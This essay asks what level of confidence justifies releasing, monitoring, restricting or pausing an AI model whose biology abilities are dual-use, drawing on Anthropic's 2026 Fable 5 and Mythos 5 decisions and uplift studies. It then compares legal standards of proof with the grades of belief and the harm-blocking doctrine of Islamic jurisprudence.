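# What confidence threshold justifies acting on uncertain claims about AI risk and benefit

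## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

A confidence threshold is how confident someone must be in an unproven claim to justify acting on it. Doctors use such thresholds when they start treatment before test results arrive, and courts use them when they convict or acquit. Companies and governments need them too, because they must decide whether to release, restrict or halt powerful AI systems while claims about the systems' dangers and benefits are still disputed. Two older traditions have worked out how much belief an action needs, the law through its standards of proof and Islamic jurisprudence through its grades of belief.

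### A finished model and four things to do with it

Suppose a developer has finished training a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Some tests suggest that the model could help a person with modest training make a biological weapon, and others suggest that it would speed up the search for new medicines. The developer cannot easily remove one ability and keep the other, because both draw on much of the same knowledge. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

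Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced something close to this in June 2026 with a model it offers in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model can help a researcher develop a treatment, but could also give a weapon-maker abilities unavailable anywhere else. The two kinds of work can look alike from outside. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

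The developer has four broad options. Plain release lets anyone use the model for anything, and it sacrifices the least if the feared harm was never going to happen. Release with monitoring also lets anyone use the model, but the developer watches for misuse and blocks suspicious requests. Restricted release admits only vetted users. A pause withholds the model from everyone outside the developer until something changes, such as better safeguards or new evidence.

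Within about three months, Anthropic's models went through every option except plain release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model of the same class as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On June 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it released Fable 5 to the public with automated filters that pass certain questions to a weaker model, and gave Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, to a small group. Three days later, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both versions stopped after a US government export-control directive. DIGIT reported that access returned in stages, with a group of US organisations regaining Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26.

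These options overlap. The filters on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so for most customers it was a monitored release. But at launch the filters blocked almost all biology questions, so for a biologist the release was close to a pause.

### Credence, thresholds and the two errors

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. If the developer's safety lead thinks there is one chance in fifty that open release would lead to a mass-casualty attack, that person's credence is 2%. An action threshold is the lowest credence that justifies a given action. Each of the four options has its own threshold, so "How sure must we be?" can be answered only for a specific action. Filtering requests has few downsides, so a very small credence in disaster may be enough to justify it, while a pause requires a higher credence because it takes the model away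 from everyone.

The threshold depends on how bad each of two errors would be. A false alarm is restricting AI when the feared harm would not have happened. A missed harm is failing to restrict AI when the feared harm is real. Anthropic accepted many small false alarms to avoid one very large missed harm. It expected its first biology filter to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". In August it retrained the filter, and in its own tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. By then, the company judged that most of what the first filter had stopped was safe to let through.

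Governments face the same two errors with less time to correct them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for enough evidence and step in too late.

An action threshold changes with the stakes of each decision. Institutions usually want a more stable threshold, so they adopt a standard of proof, which sets how strongly evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker may act on it. They also need a burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the opening case, if the test scores are inconclusive, "release unless someone shows the model is dangerous" and "hold back unless someone shows it is safe" lead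 to opposite decisions.

Anthropic's rules use both devices. The company asks whether each model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, a level of capability it calls CB-1. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model reaches CB-1, and it treats the model as though it does. The burden of proof therefore falls on the claim that the model is harmless.

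For a higher level, CB-2, the company asks whether a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to create a novel weapon. It ruled that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but still restricted access to its most sensitive biology abilities. It is less clear what would have changed the ruling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the company's similar verdict on the next model but asks what test result would have been high enough to reverse it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can hardly check whether a developer has met a standard it never stated in advance.

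### Three claims that people confuse

People arguing about AI danger often switch between three claims: that a catastrophe will happen, that the chance of a catastrophe exceeds some level, and that a particular model has a dangerous ability. These claims need different evidence, and a person can be nearly certain of one while rejecting another.

If someone loads one round into a six-chamber revolver and spins the cylinder in plain view, an onlooker can be certain that the gun can kill and that the chance of a shot is above 10%. The onlooker should still expect a click, but nobody would take that as a reason to pull the trigger.

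With the model the chain is longer. Take some invented figures for the first year after release, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have occurred:

- The model can give serious help with a biological weapon: 95%.
- A capable group tries to use it that way: 10%.
- The group gets past the safeguards: 20%.
- It completes the laboratory work and causes mass deaths: 5%.

These multiply to 0.095%, or just under one in a thousand. On these figures, the dangerous ability is close to proved. The statement "the chance of catastrophe this year exceeds one in ten thousand" is also well supported, since the estimate would have to be more than nine times too high for it to be false. The statement "a catastrophe will happen this year" is almost certainly false. So the objection that nobody has shown a catastrophe to be likely doesn't answer the claim that the risk is too high. An alarming test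 score supports only the first line of the list.

Anthropic keeps the three separate in its system card. It assumes the model has the CB-1 ability, describes the catastrophic risk that remains after its safeguards as "low, but still not negligible", and does not predict an attack. Public discussion of test results is often less careful about these distinctions. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is a review of how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

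Even the claim about ability is incomplete until we state what the ability is for. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All had safety training and a four-hour course in using language models first, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful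 resource.

So, at least with models from mid-2025, being able to answer questions did not mean being able to get novices through the bench work. Later models are stronger. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221. Only another laboratory trial could show whether later models can get novices through the bench work.

### How probable, and how well tested

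In ordinary speech, "confidence" can mean how probable a claim is or how firmly the evidence fixes that probability. For example, suppose a tested coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, while an untested coin has never been tossed and comes from a workshop that makes coins with every degree of bias. The sensible credence in heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but the evidence fixes that probability more firmly for the tested coin.

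Now toss each coin ten times, and suppose that every toss lands heads. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the outset, probability theory gives the new credence in heads as

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

The updated credence is 11/12, or about 92%, for the untested coin and 5,011/10,012, or 50.05%, for the tested coin. The starting credences were equal but rested on different amounts of evidence, which philosophers call a difference in the weight of the evidence.

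The weight of evidence behind a probability makes no difference to a single bet that must be placed at once. It matters when the person betting can toss the coin a few times first. A developer whose 1% credence in disaster rests on years of data will learn little from another month of testing and may as well decide now. If the 1% is a guess, the same month might move it to 10% or to 0.1%, and either could fall on the other side of the threshold for a pause. A short delay then provides information as well as safety. The value of that information depends on whether a good test exists and on what is lost by waiting.

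The laboratory trial is a real example of a best estimate with little weight behind it. So few participants finished that the main comparison was compatible with AI users succeeding at anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. "No significant difference" and "1.4 times" are both accurate reports of this trial, but either is misleading without the interval.

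The CB-2 ruling on Mythos 5.1 has the same weakness. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of that level, but objects that the ruling relies on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third rated it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. The review recommends using more experts and independent assessors, which would add weight to the evidence whether or not it changed the verdict.

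### Benefit claims need a threshold too

Delay could also cause deaths if claims about AI's benefits to medicine are true. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of his father, who died of a disease shortly before researchers found a cure, and said he hoped "fewer families miss a cure by a few years", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). During a public argument over AI safety that September, advocates of faster development had said that slowing the most advanced models would delay life-saving medicines. Their claim is a factual one and is as open to doubt as any claim about weapons.

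The evidence for an ability is good here as well. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) describes a survey of 80 biopharma leaders and insiders in which AI cut the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%. Novo Nordisk told Reuters that it now needs about three rounds of designing and testing a molecule, down from eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, the work takes about 12 weeks instead of 64, which saves about a year of the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to reach the market.

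There is much less evidence that patients are getting medicines sooner. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", because it is still hard to prove that drugs found with AI work in large groups of patients. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow who helped count the AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing, told Reuters that he does not expect regulators to approve them any faster.

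The developer in the opening case faces a still narrower question, which is how much sooner patients would benefit from this model than from the older ones scientists can use in the meantime. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* notes that biologists still had its Opus models when the company kept Fable away from professional drug research. A three-month delay might therefore do patients no harm. If it held back by three months a treatment that would save 20,000 lives a year, 5,000 lives would be lost. The same comparison applies to harm, since a model that only repeats what rival models already offer adds little danger. A decision-maker who wants near-proof of the danger but takes the cures on trust, or the reverse, has set two different thresholds and should justify the difference.

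There are three competing positions on how to get from such uncertain claims to a decision. Supporters of expected value multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action and choose the action with the highest total, so they mainly need to know how likely and how large the harms and benefits are. Supporters of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection before anyone has proved a serious harm, ask whether the harm would be so grave or so hard to reverse that waiting for proof would be a mistake. Those who start from the burden of proof ask whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the critic must show that it is dangerous, and which of them loses if neither can.

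## Grades of belief in Islamic jurisprudence

Muslim jurists graded beliefs to guide action centuries before anyone expressed a belief as a probability. In Islamic jurisprudence, or fiqh, jurists work out what a Muslim must, may or must not do, starting from the Qur'an and reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Their questions range from whether someone has to wash again before prayer to whether a judge may order an execution, and many depend on a fact or a point of law that nobody can settle completely. The jurists sorted beliefs into five grades and worked out which grade each kind of act requires.

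### The five grades

The highest grade is yaqin, or certainty. *The Standard of Proof for Case Conviction* (Saifuddin, 2025) collects the classical definitions. In one of them, al-Jurjani, a Persian scholar who died in 1413, defines yaqin as the conviction that a thing cannot be other than one believes it to be. The belief must also match reality, so a person who turns out to be wrong never had yaqin, however sure they felt. Other scholars described how yaqin feels, calling it calm of soul or a heart free of doubt. For example, a woman holding her house key has yaqin that she didn't leave it at work.

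Ghalabat al-zann, or preponderant belief, falls just short of certainty. The same woman hears water drumming on the roof and sees her neighbours run in with wet hair. She concludes that it is raining and disregards the possibility of a burst water tank. The legal example in Saifuddin's article is a ship that sinks in mid-ocean. A judge may rule that all the passengers died, although nobody has seen the bodies and a survivor could still turn up. Without such a ruling, their families might never be able to settle the estates.

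Al-Jurjani defined zann as accepting the weightier of two views without ruling out the other. For example, a man may think a shop is probably open on a public holiday because it was open last year, but still phone before he sets out.

Shakk, or doubt, means finding two possibilities equally likely. A worshipper who loses count and cannot say whether this is the third or fourth cycle of the prayer is in shakk. Wahm is the less likely possibility, the alternative to zann, which is the belief that one possibility is more likely. If someone thinks a shop is probably open, the possibility that it is shut is the wahm. A court treats a claim at this level as having no evidence.

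The most important boundary in practice is between zann and ghalabat al-zann, and it is hard to draw. Al-Shatibi, a jurist of Muslim Spain, wrote that zann ranges in strength from near doubt to near certainty. Ibn Abidin, who worked in Ottoman Damascus and died in 1836, offered a test. A belief is zann if a person finds one possibility stronger but cannot set the other aside, and ghalabat al-zann if the person settles on one and can set the other aside. The man who phones the shop has not set the other possibility aside, so he has only zann.

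The test is easy to use, but what a person can set aside depends partly on the evidence and partly on the consequences of a mistake. On the same evidence, the man would probably just walk to the shop if it were round the corner, but he would phone if it were two hours away. An overconfident person also passes the test too easily.

Jurists partly guarded against overconfidence by asking what a belief rested on. The Qur'an tells believers to avoid much suspicion (zann) because some of it is sin. Al-Qurtubi, a medieval commentator, took this to mean suspicion without evidence or an outward sign. If a developer's staff all feel sure that their model is harmless but have never tested it, their belief is what the jurists called bare zann.

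### Why most jurists accept less than certainty

Another verse warns that conjecture is no substitute for the truth. Most jurists applied it only to bare zann and allowed action on the stronger kind, although the verse could be read as allowing action only on yaqin. Aljassim (2025), in *Acting on Zann in the Legal Maxims* (in Arabic), gives the usual reason, which is that people often cannot reach certainty, and a law that required it would impose hardship and duties that nobody could carry out. Al-Ghazali, the eleventh-century theologian, argued from precedent that the Prophet's companions had agreed on acting on preponderant belief. Later jurists stated the result as a maxim, that strong zann takes the place of yaqin.

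*Acting on Zann and Its Applications* (Al-Imbabi, 2023) quotes al-Tufi, a jurist who died in 1316. Al-Tufi held that a duty depends on having the zann, even when the zann does not match reality. A traveller who works out the direction of Mecca from the stars and prays that way has done what was required, even if the calculation was slightly wrong. On this view, we should judge a decision by the evidence the person had when making it. A regulator that restricts a model on strong evidence has not acted wrongly just because the feared harm turns out not to be real.

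Under a companion maxim, a zann that has plainly proved mistaken no longer counts, and people must undo what they did because of it. If a passenger from the sunken ship returns alive, the heirs can no longer rely on the ruling of death. The permission to act on strong belief therefore comes with a duty to correct the act later. That duty is easier to meet after restricting an AI model, since a government can lift the restriction, than after releasing one, since nobody can recall copies that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

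In *The Economy of Certainty*, Zysow (2013) argues that the main division in Islamic legal thought is between theories that require certainty in every detail of the law and theories that admit probability. The Zahiris, a school that kept to the apparent meaning of the texts, required certainty, as did the Twelver Shia, the largest branch of Shia Islam, for much of their history. The leading schools that survive today admitted probability.

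The two sides disputed how anyone knows the rules. A jurist can be unsure whether the Prophet said something, what the words meant, or whether a rule about one case extends by analogy to another. Zysow calls those who rejected such uncertainty "materialists", because they held that a rule was valid only if its content was certain. "Formalists" accepted a rule if a qualified jurist had derived it by the proper method. A modern safety regulator that approves a company's testing procedure, without being certain of the result in each case, is a formalist in this sense.

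The formalists still wanted to recover some certainty. One way was through consensus, which marked one of several probable answers as correct. A more radical doctrine held that every qualified jurist was right on matters of probability, even when they contradicted each other. Robert Gleave, a scholar of Islamic law who wrote the foreword to Zysow's book, observes that certainty reached this way has no single content. The rival view held that one jurist was right and the others were mistaken but justified.

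Gleave explains that some jurists in Samarqand held that a command in the texts obliges a person to act as if the thing commanded were obligatory, but not to believe that it is. Anthropic similarly treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help novices make biological weapons while conceding that it could not be sure.

The materialists did not maintain their position permanently. The Twelvers eventually built a highly technical theory of probable reasoning, although the Akhbaris, a movement among them that demanded certainty, revived between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Zahiri school faded. However, Gleave sees the demand for certainty returning in the modern period, as many Muslims have become less persuaded by the idea that a legal rule is one scholar's fallible judgement.

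The demand for yaqin (certainty) is hard to apply to claims about the future. Belka, in a review of a book by the Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Raysuni, treats knowledge of the future as conjectural. If that is right, nobody can have yaqin today that a model will or won't cause a catastrophe, so requiring it from only one side decides the dispute in advance.

### Higher stakes need a higher grade

The required grade depends on what the belief will be used for. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four main Sunni schools, already applied this to the Prophet's sayings, requiring better attestation for a report on a matter of general concern than for one on a legal detail. The clearest pattern is in the courts. The hudud are fixed punishments for a short list of offences, including theft and unlawful sex. Retaliation (qisas) answers a killing or injury in kind, while for ta'zir offences the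 judge chooses the penalty. The classical requirements, as Saifuddin sets them out, are these:

| Type of case | Grade needed | Evidence that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hudud | Yaqin | Four witnesses for unlawful sex, two men for the other offences |
| Retaliation | Yaqin | Evidence as strict as for hudud |
| Blood money for killing or injury | Schools disagree | Schools disagree |
| Discretionary punishment (ta'zir) | Ghalabat al-zann | One qualified male witness |
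| Property | Ghalabat al-zann | One man and two women, or one man and the claimant's oath |
| Family | Ghalabat al-zann | Two men, or in some schools one man and two women |

The jurists who disagreed over retaliation all required yaqin before anyone lost a life or a limb. Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists, with some Hanbalis, required the same grade for retaliation as for hudud. Malikis and other Hanbalis treated blood money differently from bodily penalties. They considered it a property claim like any other, for which ghalabat al-zann is enough. The accusation may be the same in both cases, so the required grade depends on the harm a wrong verdict would do.

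As a further safeguard in hudud cases, doubt averts the punishment. Saifuddin traces this rule to a saying of the Prophet. Rabb's *Doubt in Islamic Law* describes a longer process, in which jurists explained earlier cases in terms of doubt and turned the result into an instruction that judges "avoid criminal punishments in cases of doubt".

In one of those cases, a patrol found a butcher in some ruins, holding a bloody knife over a man who had just died of stab wounds. The butcher confessed at once, and Ali, the Prophet's cousin and the fourth caliph, sentenced him to death. Before the execution, another man confessed to the killing. The butcher then explained that he had gone into the ruins to relieve himself after slaughtering a cow, and had confessed because he thought nobody would believe him over the patrol. Ali punished neither man. Rabb thinks the story is probably apocryphal, but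 jurists used it as a precedent. The second confession was hardly more reliable than the first, which had seemed just as certain a few moments earlier.

The Arabic word for doubt in this rule is shubha. Rabb shows that a judge could hold back because it was uncertain who did what, because the law was ambiguous, or because the punishment seemed morally wrong in the circumstances. Similarly, a regulator may know a model's test score exactly and still doubt whether a rule covers that model or whether the penalty would be fair.

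The butcher example also raises the question of what yaqin means in a courtroom. Saifuddin lists confession and the testimony of two men as ways to reach yaqin in hudud cases, but ghalabat al-zann in other cases. The same two witnesses can hardly be more convincing when they testify to a hudud charge such as theft. "Yaqin" here is better read as meaning that the evidence has met the strictest rules and no doubt has come up. Saifuddin comes close to this reading by admitting that absolute certainty in court is often nearly impossible.

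Jurists let doubt avert a punishment to avoid maiming or killing an innocent person, and they accepted that this would sometimes free a guilty one. The resulting harm is usually limited to what one offender does next. The same leniency is much harder to defend for AI when the missed harm is an epidemic that starts from a model's instructions. The jurists' graded standards of evidence do apply to AI, though. Evidence too weak for a fixed punishment could still be strong enough for a discretionary one, and evidence too weak to justify a pause may likewise be strong enough to justify monitoring.

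### Certainty stays until something removes it

When the evidence never reached the required grade, the jurists applied the maxim that certainty is not removed by doubt. *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2006) lists it among the five maxims that early scholars thought captured the essence of Islamic law. The maxim became Article 4 of the Mejelle, the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code.

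The maxim works through istishab, the presumption that an established state continues. *Thirty Principles Of Islamic Jurisprudence* (Milani, 2011) explains it in the chapter *Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt*. If someone borrowed money twenty years ago and can't remember whether they repaid it, and there are no documents or witnesses, jurists will treat the debt as unpaid, because the loan is certain and the repayment isn't.

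This rule sets a default, which can go against the odds. Even if most people repay their debts within twenty years, the borrower still owes the money, because a bare statistic about other people's debts does not remove a certainty about this one.

The eighth-century imam Ja'far al-Sadiq ruled on two cases that differed only in how sure a man was at the start that blood had stained his clothes. In the first case he was certain, and in the second he only suspected it. Both times he looked for the stain, found nothing, prayed, and then found blood. The imam told him to repeat the prayer in the first case but not in the second. In another ruling he said that "certainty is only dispelled when it is replaced by another certainty". Some jurists confined that sentence to ritual washing, but most Twelver jurists apply it to every area of law.

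In practice, strong evidence can often overturn a presumption. The accused is presumed innocent, but a 1996 decision of Saudi Arabia's highest judicial council, which Saifuddin cites, allows either yaqin (certainty) or ghalabat al-zann (strong probability) to overturn that presumption.

Milani gives four conditions for using the presumption. A person must first be certain that something is the case and later doubt whether it still is. The certainty and the doubt must concern the same matter, and the answer must affect a religious obligation. The first three conditions are also useful in an argument about AI.

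Suppose the developer's test scores are alarming but inconclusive. The developer can argue that nobody questioned its freedom to publish software before the tests, so its critics must prove the danger. The critics can argue that the public is currently safe from the model, because nobody outside the company has used it, so the developer must prove it harmless. Each side starts from a certainty that is followed by a doubt, and the presumption supports whichever one we choose as the established state without helping us choose.

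Under these conditions, nobody can presume that a newly trained model remains safe, because it has never been certainly safe. Certainty about an older model does not carry over, because it concerns a different matter. Changing even one part of a system can prevent earlier certainty from applying. When Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, evidence about the first filter could not by itself establish that the new one worked.

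Timing can also change who bears the burden of proof. The public had no access to Fable 5 on June 8, 2026, but by June 12, when the US government's directive stopped access, the model had been available for three days. Someone who treated the existing state of access as the default would have demanded proof from Anthropic on the first date and from the government on the second. A developer that understood this would have a reason to release early.

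### What percentages clarify and what they lose

Several modern writers have assigned percentages to the grades. According to Saifuddin, al-Raysuni puts zann and ghalabat al-zann together at 51 to 99%. *Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt* places yaqin at 100%, zann at 51 to 99%, shakk where the possibilities are equal, and wahm below 50%. The chapter adds that zann deserves more consideration the closer it comes to certainty.

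In *Decision Under Risk and Uncertainty in Fiqh and Economics*, Al-Zarqa and Al-Suhaibani (2025) compare the classical grades with probabilities in a table of thresholds and include a further category, muhal (the impossible). They conclude that acting on well-founded zann is necessary as well as permissible. They also draw a parallel between the jurists' limit of acceptable conjecture and statistical significance, the convention by which researchers decide whether a result could easily be chance. Both are agreed cut-offs, but they measure different things. A result significant at the 5% level would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect, which does not mean that the effect is 95% probable.

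Saifuddin proposes numerical thresholds because Malaysia's Shariah courts have no clear statutory standard of proof. The article identifies five interpretations of what the prosecution must show before the defence has to answer. Saifuddin would require more than 70% for property claims and 80% for ordinary offences, which in those courts carry at most three years in prison, a fine of 5,000 ringgit and six strokes. A discretionary death sentence would need at least 90%, and hudud 100%. These figures are Saifuddin's own, and no classical jurist set them.

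Percentages help distinguish shakk from the ordinary English sense of doubt. An English speaker may say "I doubt it" at 5% or at 50%, but only doubt at 50% is shakk. Percentages also show how wide a range zann covers. It includes a belief held at 51%, though Saifuddin regards zann that weak as insufficient for a judgment, even in a property case.

The main advantage of numbers over grades is that they can be combined. If a charge has four independent elements and a judge is 90% sure of each, every element passes the 80% standard, but the chance that all four are true is only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A judge who thinks only in grades could find ghalabat al-zann for each element without noticing that the charge as a whole falls below the standard. The same problem can arise in an AI safety argument that depends on four separate safeguards all working.

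Yaqin, the top of the scale, corresponds poorly to a probability of 100%. In probability theory, no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 100% under the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. The jurists' yaqin, however, can give way to another certainty. If Ali's belief in the butcher's guilt had been 100% in the mathematician's sense, the second confession could not have changed it. A literal 100% standard would also prevent courts from ever imposing a hudud punishment, since a witness can always be lying.

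Percentages also leave out whether the mind has settled and whether the belief rests on a sign in the particular case or only on a count of similar cases. Someone who holds one lottery ticket in a million is 99.9999% sure that it will lose, but keeps it until the draw. By Ibn Abidin's test that person has only zann, because the mind has not set aside the possibility of winning. The woman who heard the rain might put her belief at 98% if asked, yet hers is the stronger grade, ghalabat al-zann. The percentages rank the two beliefs in the opposite order.

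Applying the scale directly to AI does the most damage at the lowest grades. According to Milani's chapter, Islamic law does not consider statements that rest on shakk or wahm. On the invented figures for the developer's model, the claim that a catastrophe will happen is wahm, so a judge who followed the scale would ignore it. Yet on the same evidence, the claim that the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in ten thousand could be ghalabat al-zann. The grades measure how well a claim is established, not how large a risk is tolerable. Jurists had a separate doctrine for lawful acts that might lead to harm, called sadd al-dhara'i or "blocking the means".

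## When Islamic law forbids a lawful act because it may lead to harm

Sadd al-dhara'i allows a jurist to forbid something lawful because of what it leads to. Jurists base it on a verse of the Qur'an that tells Muslims not to insult other people's idols, since the worshippers might insult God in return. The insult is wrong because of the likely response, even though it is not wrong in itself and the Muslim may mean well.

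*The Tenth Source*, a chapter on the legal method of Malik, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, explains that under this doctrine jurists judge an act by its result and leave the person's intention to God. A trader who cuts prices to hurt a rival may be sinning, but the sale is valid because the buyers gain from it. Because of this focus on results, the doctrine is the part of Islamic law most similar to restricting a technology, since people who build a dangerous technology seldom intend the harm.

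Abdul Majid (2023), *Al-Dharā'iʿ dalam Ijtihad Menurut Al-Qarāfiyy dan Al-Shāṭibiyy* (in Malay), gives an example that resembles the problem of a model that can help with both medicines and weapons. A farmer sprays poison on vegetables to kill insects, which is a lawful purpose, and does not intend to harm the customers. Jurists forbid the spraying if they expect it to kill someone and allow it if they don't, so the ruling depends on how strong that expectation has to be.

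### Al-Shatibi's four degrees of likelihood

Al-Shatibi, a jurist in Muslim Spain, classified lawful acts by how likely they are to cause harm. The standard examples below come from *The Tenth Source* and Okenwa's *The Principle of Sadd adh-Dharī‘ah (Blocking the Means)*.

| Likelihood of harm | Stock cases | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Digging a well beside the door of a dark house | All four main Sunni schools forbid it |
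| Most probable | Selling weapons during a civil war, or grapes to a winemaker | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid it; scholars dispute whether the others do |
| Frequent but not predominant | Deferred sales that can disguise a loan at interest | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid it; Hanafis and Shafi'is allow it |
| Rare | Digging a well where people don't normally fall in, or growing grapes | All four schools allow it |

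Harm is "most probable" when a jurist has preponderant belief that it will follow.

Wells and grapes each appear twice in the table because the class depends on the circumstances as well as the act. A farmer may grow grapes even though some will become wine, but selling them to someone known to make wine falls in a different class. By the same reasoning, giving a powerful biology model to a hospital falls in a different class from giving it to a stranger who has asked how to spread a disease. This favours restricting who can use a model over banning it.

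The likelihood of harm can also change over time. Okenwa tells how the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz forbade his governors to accept gifts. One governor objected that the Prophet himself had accepted them. The caliph replied that those had been real gifts, but that gifts to officials had since become bribes.

The classes also depend on what we count. Growing grapes rarely leads to wine if we count farm by farm, but across a whole country some grapes are certain to become wine. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million misuses it. Any one user is unlikely to misuse it, but the release will lead to about 100 cases of misuse. Since the developer makes one decision for all these users, counting by release is fairer. But by that count almost any popular product, including kitchen knives, is certain to lead to some harm, so we cannot decide what to forbid by likelihood alone.

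### The cases on which the schools disagree

Al-Qarafi, a Maliki jurist of thirteenth-century Egypt, sorted the same kinds of cases into three classes by how far jurists agreed about them. All jurists forbade digging a well in a public road or poisoning people's food, and all allowed farmers to grow grapes. They disagreed about cases such as deferred sales.

In Okenwa's version of a deferred sale, one person sells another a television for 50,000 naira, payable in six months, and then buys it back for 40,000 naira in cash. The seller has the television again, while the buyer has 40,000 naira and owes 50,000. Islamic law allows each sale, but together they amount to a loan with 10,000 naira of interest, which it forbids.

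People often use deferred sales in this way, but not so often that a jurist can presume it in a particular case. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, forbade them anyway. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i, who founded the other two schools, allowed them. They reasoned that the law permits sale and that only certainty or preponderant belief could override that permission. Carr explains in *Does the Shafi'i school use Sadd al-Dharia' as a source of law?* that al-Shafi'i ruled on the outward form of a transaction and treated fears about where it might lead as conjecture.

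Malik's case rested partly on how many harms deferred sales actually caused. Because there were so many, he gave the duty to protect people from harm more weight than the permission to trade. His case also rested on precedents. The Prophet forbade a lender to accept a gift from a debtor because the gift could be interest in disguise, although many such gifts must have been innocent. The precedents are the strongest part of the argument, since they show that Islamic law sometimes forbids an act that is less likely than not to cause harm. A Shafi'i could still reply that the Prophet's authority to forbid particular acts does not give later jurists a general power to do the same.

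The schools' positions are less tidy than the table suggests. Al-Shatibi claimed that all scholars rejected wartime weapons sales, but according to Okenwa, the twentieth-century scholar Abu Zahra found that only the Malikis and Hanbalis considered them forbidden. Al-Qarafi insisted that other schools also blocked means and that the Malikis just did it more. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist of the Zahiri school, rejected the doctrine altogether. That fits his school's demand for certainty, because such a ban rests on a likelihood of harm.

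In modern terms, Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i set an action threshold above 50%. Malik's was lower, but neither he nor his followers put a figure on it. Under the invented figures, the chance that the developer's model leads to mass deaths in its first year is just under one in a thousand. Al-Shatibi would have called that rare, and if only likelihood counted, even the strictest of the four schools would allow the release.

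### When danger makes up for low frequency

The severity of the harm also matters. Shamsuddin (2024), in *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ*, reports the modern scholar al-Burhani's view that an act can be strongly enough linked to harm either because the harm is frequent or because it is so dangerous. Abdul Majid ranks harm to life as worse than harm to property, and harm to many people as worse than harm to a few.

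Al-Burhani's view is close to expected-value reasoning. Suppose a well has a 60% chance of killing one person, or 0.6 expected deaths. If the developer's release has a 0.095% chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected deaths are 950. The epidemic is over 600 times less likely than the accident at the well, but the release's expected death toll is more than 1,500 times as high.

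Under al-Burhani's principle, a rare disaster can justify a ban, but he did not go as far as multiplying harm by probability. He gave no rate at which greater danger makes up for lower frequency, so we can't use his principle to work out when a disaster is too rare to justify a ban.

Ibn al-Qayyim, a Hanbali jurist in fourteenth-century Damascus, weighed benefits as well as harms, as an expected-value calculation does. He set apart acts that are harmful by design, such as drinking wine, and lawful acts done for a forbidden purpose. For other acts, he asked whether the harm outweighed the benefit. He allowed a man to look at a woman he might marry, because he thought the benefit outweighed the risk of temptation. He forbade a widow to adorn herself during the waiting period before she could remarry, because he thought the harm was greater.

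His teacher Ibn Taymiyya applied the same comparison to rare harms. He held that an act which only occasionally leads to something forbidden is itself forbidden unless it has a greater benefit. Under this rule, the developer could not defend a release just by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely. It would also have to show a benefit large enough to justify the risk.

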